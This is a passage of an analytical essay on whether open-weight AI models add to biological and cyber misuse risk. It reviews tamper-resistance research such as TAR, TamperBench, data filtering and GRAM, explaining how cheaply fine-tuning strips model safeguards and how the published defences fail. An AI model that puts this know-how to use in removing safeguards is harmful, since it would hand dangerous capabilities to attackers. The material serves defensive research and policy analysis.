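In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a set of separate abilities, and that a model can describe each of them well enough to guide someone. Their historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus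 from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The bomb-maker's case shows that at least one determined person could master demanding practical work. But we can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive takes different skills from handling viruses. The conversations with the models have a more serious weakness, because Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, and nobody tested the guidance in a laboratory.

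Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory. They expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn the necessary sterile technique and visual judgement from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, so tacit knowledge was less of a barrier to this task than specialists had thought, perhaps largely because of videos. In the DNA task, part of the difficulty was that some explicit information was wrong. Brent and McKelvey therefore seem right that tacit knowledge is an unreliable defence. But almost nobody completed the central tasks, so their stronger conclusion, that 2024 models could already guide a motivated user through the entire process, looks premature.

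The other reply to them is that knowledge of any kind is only part of what an attacker needs. In an interview RAND published in October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said that getting information from a model is one small step. An attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In August she had told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

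A long series of obstacles protects people well if a model helps with only one of them, but less well if it helps with all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four stages and an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Tripling the chance at one stage raises this to three in 10,000, while tripling it at every stage raises it to 81 in 10,000. Real stages would not be independent, as this calculation assumes. Most trials measure only the laboratory stage, so they could miss much of the effect of a model that helps at every stage.

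The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why the other stages matter. In 1995 it made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway, and it could have killed hundreds or more if it had handled the release better. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work. Current models are good at planning in other fields and might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes.

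Lack of motive may be the largest obstacle to a mass-casualty biological attack. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and medicine every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that people with the skill to carry out an attack usually don't want to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give that skill to people who already want to kill. The number of peaceful biologists doesn't show how large this risk is, because the risk depends on how many would-be killers lack only the skill, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

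Premise 1 is therefore plausible but unproven. Models answer practical virology questions better than most virologists, and they save expert teams days or weeks. But beginners using 2025 models did little better in the laboratory than beginners using a search engine. A laboratory trial could show in a few months whether beginners would do much better with models from 2026 or 2027.

### How close open-weight models come

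Nearly all of this evidence is about closed models. It applies to open-weight models after the frontier lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

Guerra said in the RAND interview that her team had evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She named no models and gave no scores, so "quite comparable" could mean that the open-weight models were several months behind.

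The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI tested it against two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on computer-attack and biology tasks and found that it trailed them by a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, even though nobody had tampered with it. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

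Britain's AI Security Institute measured a similar gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

If biology follows the same pattern, the abilities that led Anthropic to say in April that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 should have reached open-weight models between August and November 2026. The estimate is uncertain because the best measurements of the lag are for hacking, and a model can match another on tests without being as useful to someone with an unusual problem. But if it is right, people can already download a model that Anthropic would keep behind heavy safeguards. The company's broadly available Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger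 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), and researchers must apply for the less restricted Mythos version.

Developers of open-weight models have published little that would help to check whether expert-level advice puts mass harm within reach. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing practices suited to models that anyone can alter. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four main standards, and most met none.

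### Computer attacks, where no laboratory is needed

A cyberattack avoids most of the obstacles that slow a biological attack. A model can write the attack program itself, so the attacker needs no manual skill and no materials beyond a computer. If the program fails, an error message appears within seconds, and the attacker can paste it into the model and try again. A failed virology experiment can take a week and may give no clue about what went wrong.

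Attackers have begun using open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg the following month.

The finding shows that criminals will use a published model when it is convenient, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without one. In its threat-hunting report of August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) describes attackers using AI to produce malicious code and commands, and hijacking companies' own AI systems. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* reports CrowdStrike's count that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025, and its view that AI has mainly sped up existing techniques and seldom created new ones. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its counts deserve some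 caution. By its account, most of the help has been of grade 3, and attackers found it useful.

Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent, said in November that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a level at which real harm is possible. He may well be right about biology, but people may not misuse that ability in the way they misuse hacking ability. Hackers can make money from an attack, repeat it against thousands of targets and learn from each failure. Far fewer people try to start an epidemic, and those who do have no comparable income and few chances to practise. Years could pass without any known biological misuse of an open-weight model, but that would be little evidence of how much damage the first successful attempt might do.

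## Whether a model can be trained to resist tampering

Filters and account bans don't protect a published model, so its developer has to build any safeguard into the weights. Developers usually train the model to refuse, by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Premise 2 of the security argument is that someone who wants the dangerous answers can get them despite any safeguard. This is clearly true of ordinary refusal training, and researchers have spent several years looking for a stronger safeguard that would make the premise false.

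### Why refusals are weak protection

A model acquires most of its knowledge in its main training, over trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It makes the opening words of a refusal very likely whenever a question looks harmful, and once those words are likely, the training has nothing left to correct. It changes how the model responds but does not train the model to lose the facts it would have used to answer, so that knowledge remains.

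A 2023 paper by Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place. Further fine-tuning on a related task quickly revives them. Developers have also tried "unlearning", extra training meant to delete knowledge of a subject from a finished model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and very little further training has brought it back.

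In *TamperBench*, the main comparative study, researchers removed the safeguards from every one of the 21 open-weight models they tested.

Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 open and closed models responded to 398 questions about dangerous biology that they should refuse to answer for the public. The most cautious model refused nearly all of them, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. This may mean only that the developers of open models have not tried very hard to make them refuse. Some of the closed models' advantage also comes from safeguards outside the weights. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within three months because Google began blocking requests at its programming interface.

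### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known attempt at something stronger is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The idea is to attack the model repeatedly during training and reward it for staying safe afterwards. For dangerous knowledge, it works like this:

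1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering.
2. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)
3. The program measures how well the altered copy now predicts dangerous text.
4. It changes the original model's weights in the direction that would have left the altered copy less useful to an attacker. It also penalises any loss of ordinary ability.
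5. It throws the copy away and starts again with another simulated attack, for 750 rounds in all.

The program tries to make a single total as small as possible. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set it at

total penalty = 4 × (danger left after a simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary abilities).

The second term is necessary because a developer could make any model safe by replacing its weights with random numbers. The first term needed a careful definition because when the researchers simply rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to spoil the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. It worked better to reward the model when the attacked copy spread its guesses evenly over many possible next tokens, and this defense eventually held up through all 64 steps.

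Tamirisa and colleagues then ran up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but contain nothing directly hazardous.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR | Score with TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
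| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR outperformed the rival defences. After the same attacks, the biology score rose back to 61.3% with the best of them. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points on average, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. In a separate test, attackers got harmful answers to 63.9% of requests from a TAR model, compared with 72.5% from a model with ordinary refusals.

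The experiment also left out some attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that nobody would use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since anyone able to do so could train a model without safeguards. That seems fair if the worry is small groups. More seriously, TAR did less well against some attacks that differed from those used in training. The researchers showed that they could patch such gaps once they knew about them. After a model's weights are published, however, developers can't patch the copies people have downloaded, and attackers can look for gaps that nobody tested.

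### How the defences did in TamperBench

Developers of defences have usually chosen their own attacks to test against and their own measures of safety and usefulness. *TamperBench*, from February 2026, compares four well-known defences and finds no safety measure that all four teams used. Many tests also ran each attack with only one or a few settings, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

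The TamperBench team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 combinations of settings for each kind. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They kept the highest score for each kind of tampering, counting only cases where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, they would have counted some attacks that left the model too damaged to be useful. One model with 8 billion weights, for example, answered harmful requests readily after its general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

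All 21 models, including five with special defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without it. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, against about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers that weren't in the requested format. Few developers would publish a model with a defence that did so much damage.

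The team then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. TAR reduced the average score under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacks still mostly worked.

The defences did better when the team weakened the attack and tuned each defence to resist it. One defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with the tuned defences. So the inventors' claims had some basis, but they relied on testing against weak attacks. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences "don't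 yet appear strong enough to guarantee" a published model's safety.

Nearly all the models in the study had 8 billion weights or fewer, far below the trillions in the largest open releases. In a smaller test, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight relative, so there was no sign that size alone gives protection. The scores show that the safeguards failed, but since a small model's convincing answer may be wrong, they don't show that the models could help anyone in a laboratory.

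TamperBench also tested only whether models would refuse, not whether a defence could keep knowledge out of reach. Rosati and colleagues had covered part of that gap in a February 2026 paper. They attacked ten earlier defences meant to suppress biological knowledge, and all ten failed once they varied the settings. The quickest attacks on TAR needed about 66 steps to raise the model's biology score above 60%, compared with about 10 for an unprotected model. TAR therefore slowed the attacker by a factor of about six, a real but small effect. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who has worked on such defences, says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that safeguards added after the main training withstand a couple of hundred steps at best.

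### What tampering costs

Whether a few hundred steps would deter anyone depends on how much they cost. The earlier rule that training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations gives a rough estimate. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights for each token and its developer spent 10²⁶ FLOP on training it. Someone tampers with it by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, which is about 330 steps at 30,000 tokens a step. The computation required is

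6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about 3 parts in 100 million of the original training run. If that run cost $100 million, the tampering would cost about $3. An attacker who made 40 attempts at each of nine methods, as the TamperBench researchers did, would still spend only about $1,000.

We can also turn the question round and ask how long a safeguard would have to last for tampering to cost 1% of the original run. One per cent of 10²⁶ is 10²⁴ FLOP, and

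10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 50 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹² tokens.

The safeguard would have to survive about 3.3 trillion tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than 300,000 times as many as in the first example. A developer might settle for making the attacker spend only $10,000. Under the same assumptions, the safeguard would then have to survive about 33 billion tokens, 3,300 times as many as in the first example.

A real model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would probably be larger than this one, because by the same rule a model with 50 billion active weights would need over 300 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. Ten times as many active weights would raise the cost of tampering to about $30. The calculation also leaves out the cost of collecting suitable data and of renting machines with enough memory to hold all the weights, including those inactive for a given token. Even together, the larger model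 and these added costs are unlikely to close a gap of several thousandfold. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they say it is unclear how hard it would be to get the data.

### Whether better models supply the missing skill

Besides money, an attacker needs some engineering skill. AI models will probably supply more and more of that skill, since they are already good at programming. If so, each new generation of models would make the safeguards on earlier ones easier to break.

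This makes little difference for ordinary refusals, because removing them already takes hardly any skill. People have posted thousands of models with the refusals removed, and software can automatically search for the settings that remove them effectively. RAND's evaluators found it trivial to strip refusals from the open-weight models they tested.

Skill matters more against a stronger defence. For example, the attack that Rosati and colleagues devised against their own method requires the attacker to know how the defence works. An open-weight model without refusals would help with this if it could read the relevant research and write the code. Developers can also use AI to look for weaknesses, but they have to finish before release. The safeguard does not change after that, while attackers can keep trying with newer models for years.

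The claim is therefore plausible for future defences, but no published study seems to have compared people tampering with and without AI help. A coding assistant can find a way to expose knowledge that is still in a model's weights, but if the model never had that knowledge, the attacker also needs good material to teach it with. This gives developers a reason to consider filtering training data.

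### What a higher cost would still achieve

A safeguard that makes tampering harder can be useful without stopping everyone. Rosati and colleagues write that even requiring a substantial training budget to defeat a safeguard would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and not states. This understates the safeguard's value to the security argument. Premise 1 is about small groups who need a model's advice because they lack expertise, and many of them would also lack the skill and money to defeat a good safeguard. States that want biological weapons can hire biologists instead of relying on a model.

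One capable person can break the safeguard and post the result for everyone else. Breaking it therefore has to be hard enough to deter the most able person willing to share a copy, who may be a hobbyist with no interest in weapons. Developers might do better to use such safeguards for a narrow area of dangerous biology than for refusals in general. Hobbyists who dislike being refused would have less reason to attack a narrow safeguard, since almost none of them want to grow viruses. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would work, and it would not stop someone who altered a model for private use. Someone who can equip a laboratory is also unlikely to be deterred by a few thousand dollars in computing costs.

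A more modest use of tamper resistance is to prevent accidents. Companies that fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and TamperBench recorded this in many models. One defence, CRL, did almost nothing against malicious attacks but reduced the average harmfulness score after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. A hospital or school that adapts a model could benefit from that reduction.

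### What remains unsolved

The 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list run from the choice of training data to tracing models after release.

| Stage | Problems | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which dangerous abilities filtering can prevent, how to filter huge collections in many languages, and whether such abilities can arise from harmless data |
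| Training | 3 | How to make unlearning last, how to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects, and how to stop it using dangerous information that it looks up |
| Testing under tampering | 4 | How to build reliable tests, which alterations represent the worst case, how to identify the attacks and defences that matter, and how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Whether outsiders can reconstruct parts of a model that the developer holds back, how to make such arrangements affordable, and whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
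| Tracing models | 3 | How to identify a model found in circulation, and how to establish where it came from and how people have trained or altered it |

A developer could also teach a model wrong information about a dangerous procedure, so that someone who removed its refusals would get instructions that fail. So far, models trained this way have not reliably given the false information when questions were worded differently, and teaching a model one false fact can disrupt its other knowledge.

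Casper and colleagues write that there "might be fundamental limitations" on how deeply further training can remove knowledge from an already trained model. They don't claim to have shown this, and they list several approaches that researchers have hardly tried. Developers could run tamper-resistance training for much longer, build it into the main training, or use a wider range of simulated attacks. Because some obvious experiments haven't been done, past failures are less conclusive. In his talk, Casper calls progress so far very limited but says he is excited about what could come soon.

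The February result by Rosati and colleagues comes closest to a proof that tamper resistance is impossible. It covers defences that slow down the attacker's training, and the researchers tested it on a small model protected by their own method. Even at the strongest setting tested, an informed attacker could restore normal training by using about six times as much memory and taking 7.5 seconds per step, up from 2.7. Defences of this kind have failed before, and the result gives a mathematical reason to expect them to fail.

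Rosati and colleagues showed in October that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist tampering. They constructed a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a harmful task and still learns it in a single step. Because the example is artificial, it doesn't establish how quickly a real language model would learn virology.

The February paper suggests looking next at encryption and hardware that checks what it is running. With one form of encryption, a developer could publish a scrambled model that works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The hardware checks would require specialised machines that many users don't have. Even if either method became practical, users could no longer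 run the model independently, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

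## Whether dangerous knowledge can be left out of a model

Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all try to block access to knowledge that a model already has, whereas data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the training data. Whether premise 2 still holds after filtering depends on how hard it is to teach the model the missing knowledge, or to make the model useful without it.

### How filtering differs from unlearning

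The training data for a language model can run to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Data filtering therefore relies on software, and usually goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a subject to leave out and collects examples of text about it, along with harmless text about neighbouring subjects.
2. It uses the examples to train a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to belong to the unwanted subject.
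3. A program scores the documents and discards those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous documents and also throws away more harmless ones.
4. The developer fills the gap with other text, so that the amount of training stays the same.
5. It trains the model from scratch on what remains.

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on dangerous text while staying good at everything else. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign similar probabilities to many possible next tokens in dangerous text. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes such text. Both need little enough compute that developers can apply them shortly before release. But the knowledge tends to remain, because it is spread across weights that the model also uses for other things.

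Filtering avoids that problem, but developers must decide what to filter out before the main training. If they discover a gap in the filter afterward, they can't close it without training again, which for the largest models means repeating a very large expense.

Filtering is likely to leave gaps, because models learn even from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents would have to discard the entire page to remove such a phrase.

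### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford carried out the most thorough public test of filtering as a protection against tampering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

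To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and passed those with fewer than two, which made up over 90% of the total. A classifier could then read the rest and clear the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

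The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of those in the main training phase and 9% in a final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded 5% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, rather than on real weapons knowledge. The questions cover background biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The public version is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For comparison, the team stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50%. So they made two harder versions. In one, they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other,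 they never showed the model the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the first, although circuit breaking lowered the score further. The team found no loss in abilities outside biology, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

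The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, while defences added after training usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no knowledge of the missing subject.

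This is a big improvement on earlier defences, but the attack still needed little compute. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, the same fine-tuning on a model with 50 billion active weights would cost about $90. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more.

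The researchers think data would be the attacker's main expense. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that good fine-tuning data on a truly dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert's help. If so, filtering is a good defense against the small groups in premise 1, which lack such an expert. The estimate is rough, though, and the price may fall as other models get better at choosing and writing the data. An attacker who had an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability wouldn't need the data at all.

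Supplying a model with documents takes even less effort. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions about abstracts of threat-related papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

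The researchers also tried to misinform the filtered models about biological threats by mixing false information into the final phase of training. This failed, and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made them familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also does less to prevent bad behaviour in general. Other researchers had found that leaving abusive text out of the training data did not reliably make a model resist requests for abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

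The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, though it describes its ratings as best guesses. The institute also helped to run Deep Ignorance, so the rating doesn't independently confirm that study's results. The models in Deep Ignorance were small and not trained as chatbots, and a better attack might have broken them sooner.

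### Results from other filters

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, with no significant loss on harmless tests.

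Their results also show that a filter's effects are hard to predict. The classifier that performed best on sample documents was too expensive to run on the entire collection. When the researchers used it as a second check on a cheaper classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They left the effect of hostile fine-tuning for later research.

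OpenAI has tried something similar on released models. It reduced the amount of biological text used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models. It did not do this for its closed model o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests. The company expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the biology performance of gpt-oss was "not off trend". Perhaps OpenAI removed too little, or perhaps the model's reasoning made up for the missing text. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would weaken the case for filtering. OpenAI did draw one hopeful inference, that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the missing text.

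More precise filters may do better. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark individual tokens, and the model learned nothing from the marked ones. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject, and biology for a related subject that the model should retain. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Discarding whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

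Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This addresses a common worry that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject won't identify the questions it should refuse. Better refusal would mainly help a company that hosts a filtered model.

### A biological model that relearned viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. It predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would be bad at working with human viruses.

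Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how long the effect of leaving out dangerous knowledge lasts. Their test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

First, they fine-tuned the model on all but one species of a viral genus (a group of closely related species). Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, it predicted the missing species as accurately as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Leaving out a whole genus made the missing knowledge much harder to recover. In one viral family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's prediction error on the missing genus by about a fifth, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

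Filtering had not removed all of the ability. Evo 2's direct predictions of how mutations affect human viruses were poor, with a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But when the researchers fitted a simple formula to the model's internal signals, the correlation rose to 0.159 without any fine-tuning. That is about the same as the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

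The same technique gave a correlation of 0.46 for the severity of influenza in mice. But the researchers fitted that formula to only 37 examples, and a language model never trained on DNA sequences reached about 0.26, so part of the correlation can't come from what Evo 2 learned about viruses. Scale AI, where many of the team worked, says a correlation of about 0.2 for mutations is far too low for reliable misuse. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt filters, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous.

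Evo 2 seems to have learned the subject left out of its training data much more easily than the language models in Deep Ignorance learned theirs, although the tests were too different for an exact comparison. One possible reason is that a step in a laboratory method may appear in only a few papers, while genomes follow patterns that recur across many organisms. A model can learn those patterns from the genomes its developers leave in.

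### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces one model that is ignorant for everybody, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wanted to serve them as well would have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get both from one training run. The research company AE Studio carried out the work with Anthropic. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and it works as follows:

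1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn from it. Now and then the program also switches on a module at random, so that general abilities don't come to depend on whether the modules are there.
3. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, and the general weights learn only some of the time.
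4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing and could keep the full version for approved laboratories.

Roland and colleagues first tested deletable modules in a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories, with story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. They then trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and hardly affected general performance. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

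GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With the labels removed from half the training data, the filtered model was as good at the subjects it was meant to lack as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM was only as good as one 60% of the way through. Once a module has begun to specialise, it apparently also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on its subject. That would matter because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

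In a third experiment they trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. When they deleted a module, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects. But according to the researchers' summary, the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

The evidence on resistance to tampering is more limited for GRAM than for filtering. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in Deep Ignorance. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, but it reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of the knowledge.

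They also measured only how well the models predict text. Turning such a model into an assistant could strengthen or weaken the separation, and nobody has shown which. Kimi K3 also has 560 times as many weights as the largest model they tested. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless mentioned the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

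Other groups are working on variations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a forerunner of GRAM that reserves some of a model's existing weights for sensitive knowledge and sets them to zero after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design Kimi K3 uses. This method moves hazardous knowledge into a few added blocks, which the developer can then remove, and freezes the weights that all the blocks share. Any hazardous knowledge already in those shared weights would presumably stay there.

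### A good reasoner with a library

If a model reasoned as well as the best living scientist but had never read any virology, someone could still download it, copy a few thousand virology papers onto the same machine and ask it for help. Filtering virology out of the training data may achieve little if the model can learn the subject from those papers.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may, in principle, achieve very little. People originally worked out virology without a textbook, and a good scientist can enter a new field by reading. With GRAM, larger models predicted virology text better than smaller ones even without their virology module, so general ability makes up for some missing knowledge. It might make up for much more in a model hundreds of times larger.

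The open-book test in Deep Ignorance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it didn't measure whether a filtered model could work from a library of papers. The researchers gave the model the abstract that contained the answer, so it only had to read. With a library, it would have to find the right papers, notice where they contradict each other and combine them into a plan.

Kyle O'Brien has written that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to help much if it is deeply ignorant. His team also argues that giving a model documents matters less than it seems to, since anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the same tool without the model. This argument is convincing for a model that only repeats what it finds, but not for the scientist in the thought experiment, who helps by understanding the papers and applying them to a failed experiment.

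A reader asked Roland and colleagues the same question online, whether GRAM would still be useful once models can rederive missing knowledge. They replied that it would, because a model that has to process virology material needs more computation than one already trained on it, and because a developer can watch for people giving a model such material. The second reason applies only to closed models.

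The first reason doesn't amount to much either. Reading a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, a third of what training on it takes. For a model with 50 billion active weights and a library of 10 million tokens, perhaps a thousand papers, the computation is

2 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about $1 at the price assumed earlier. Very long texts require extra work that this leaves out, but the bill would still be trivial.

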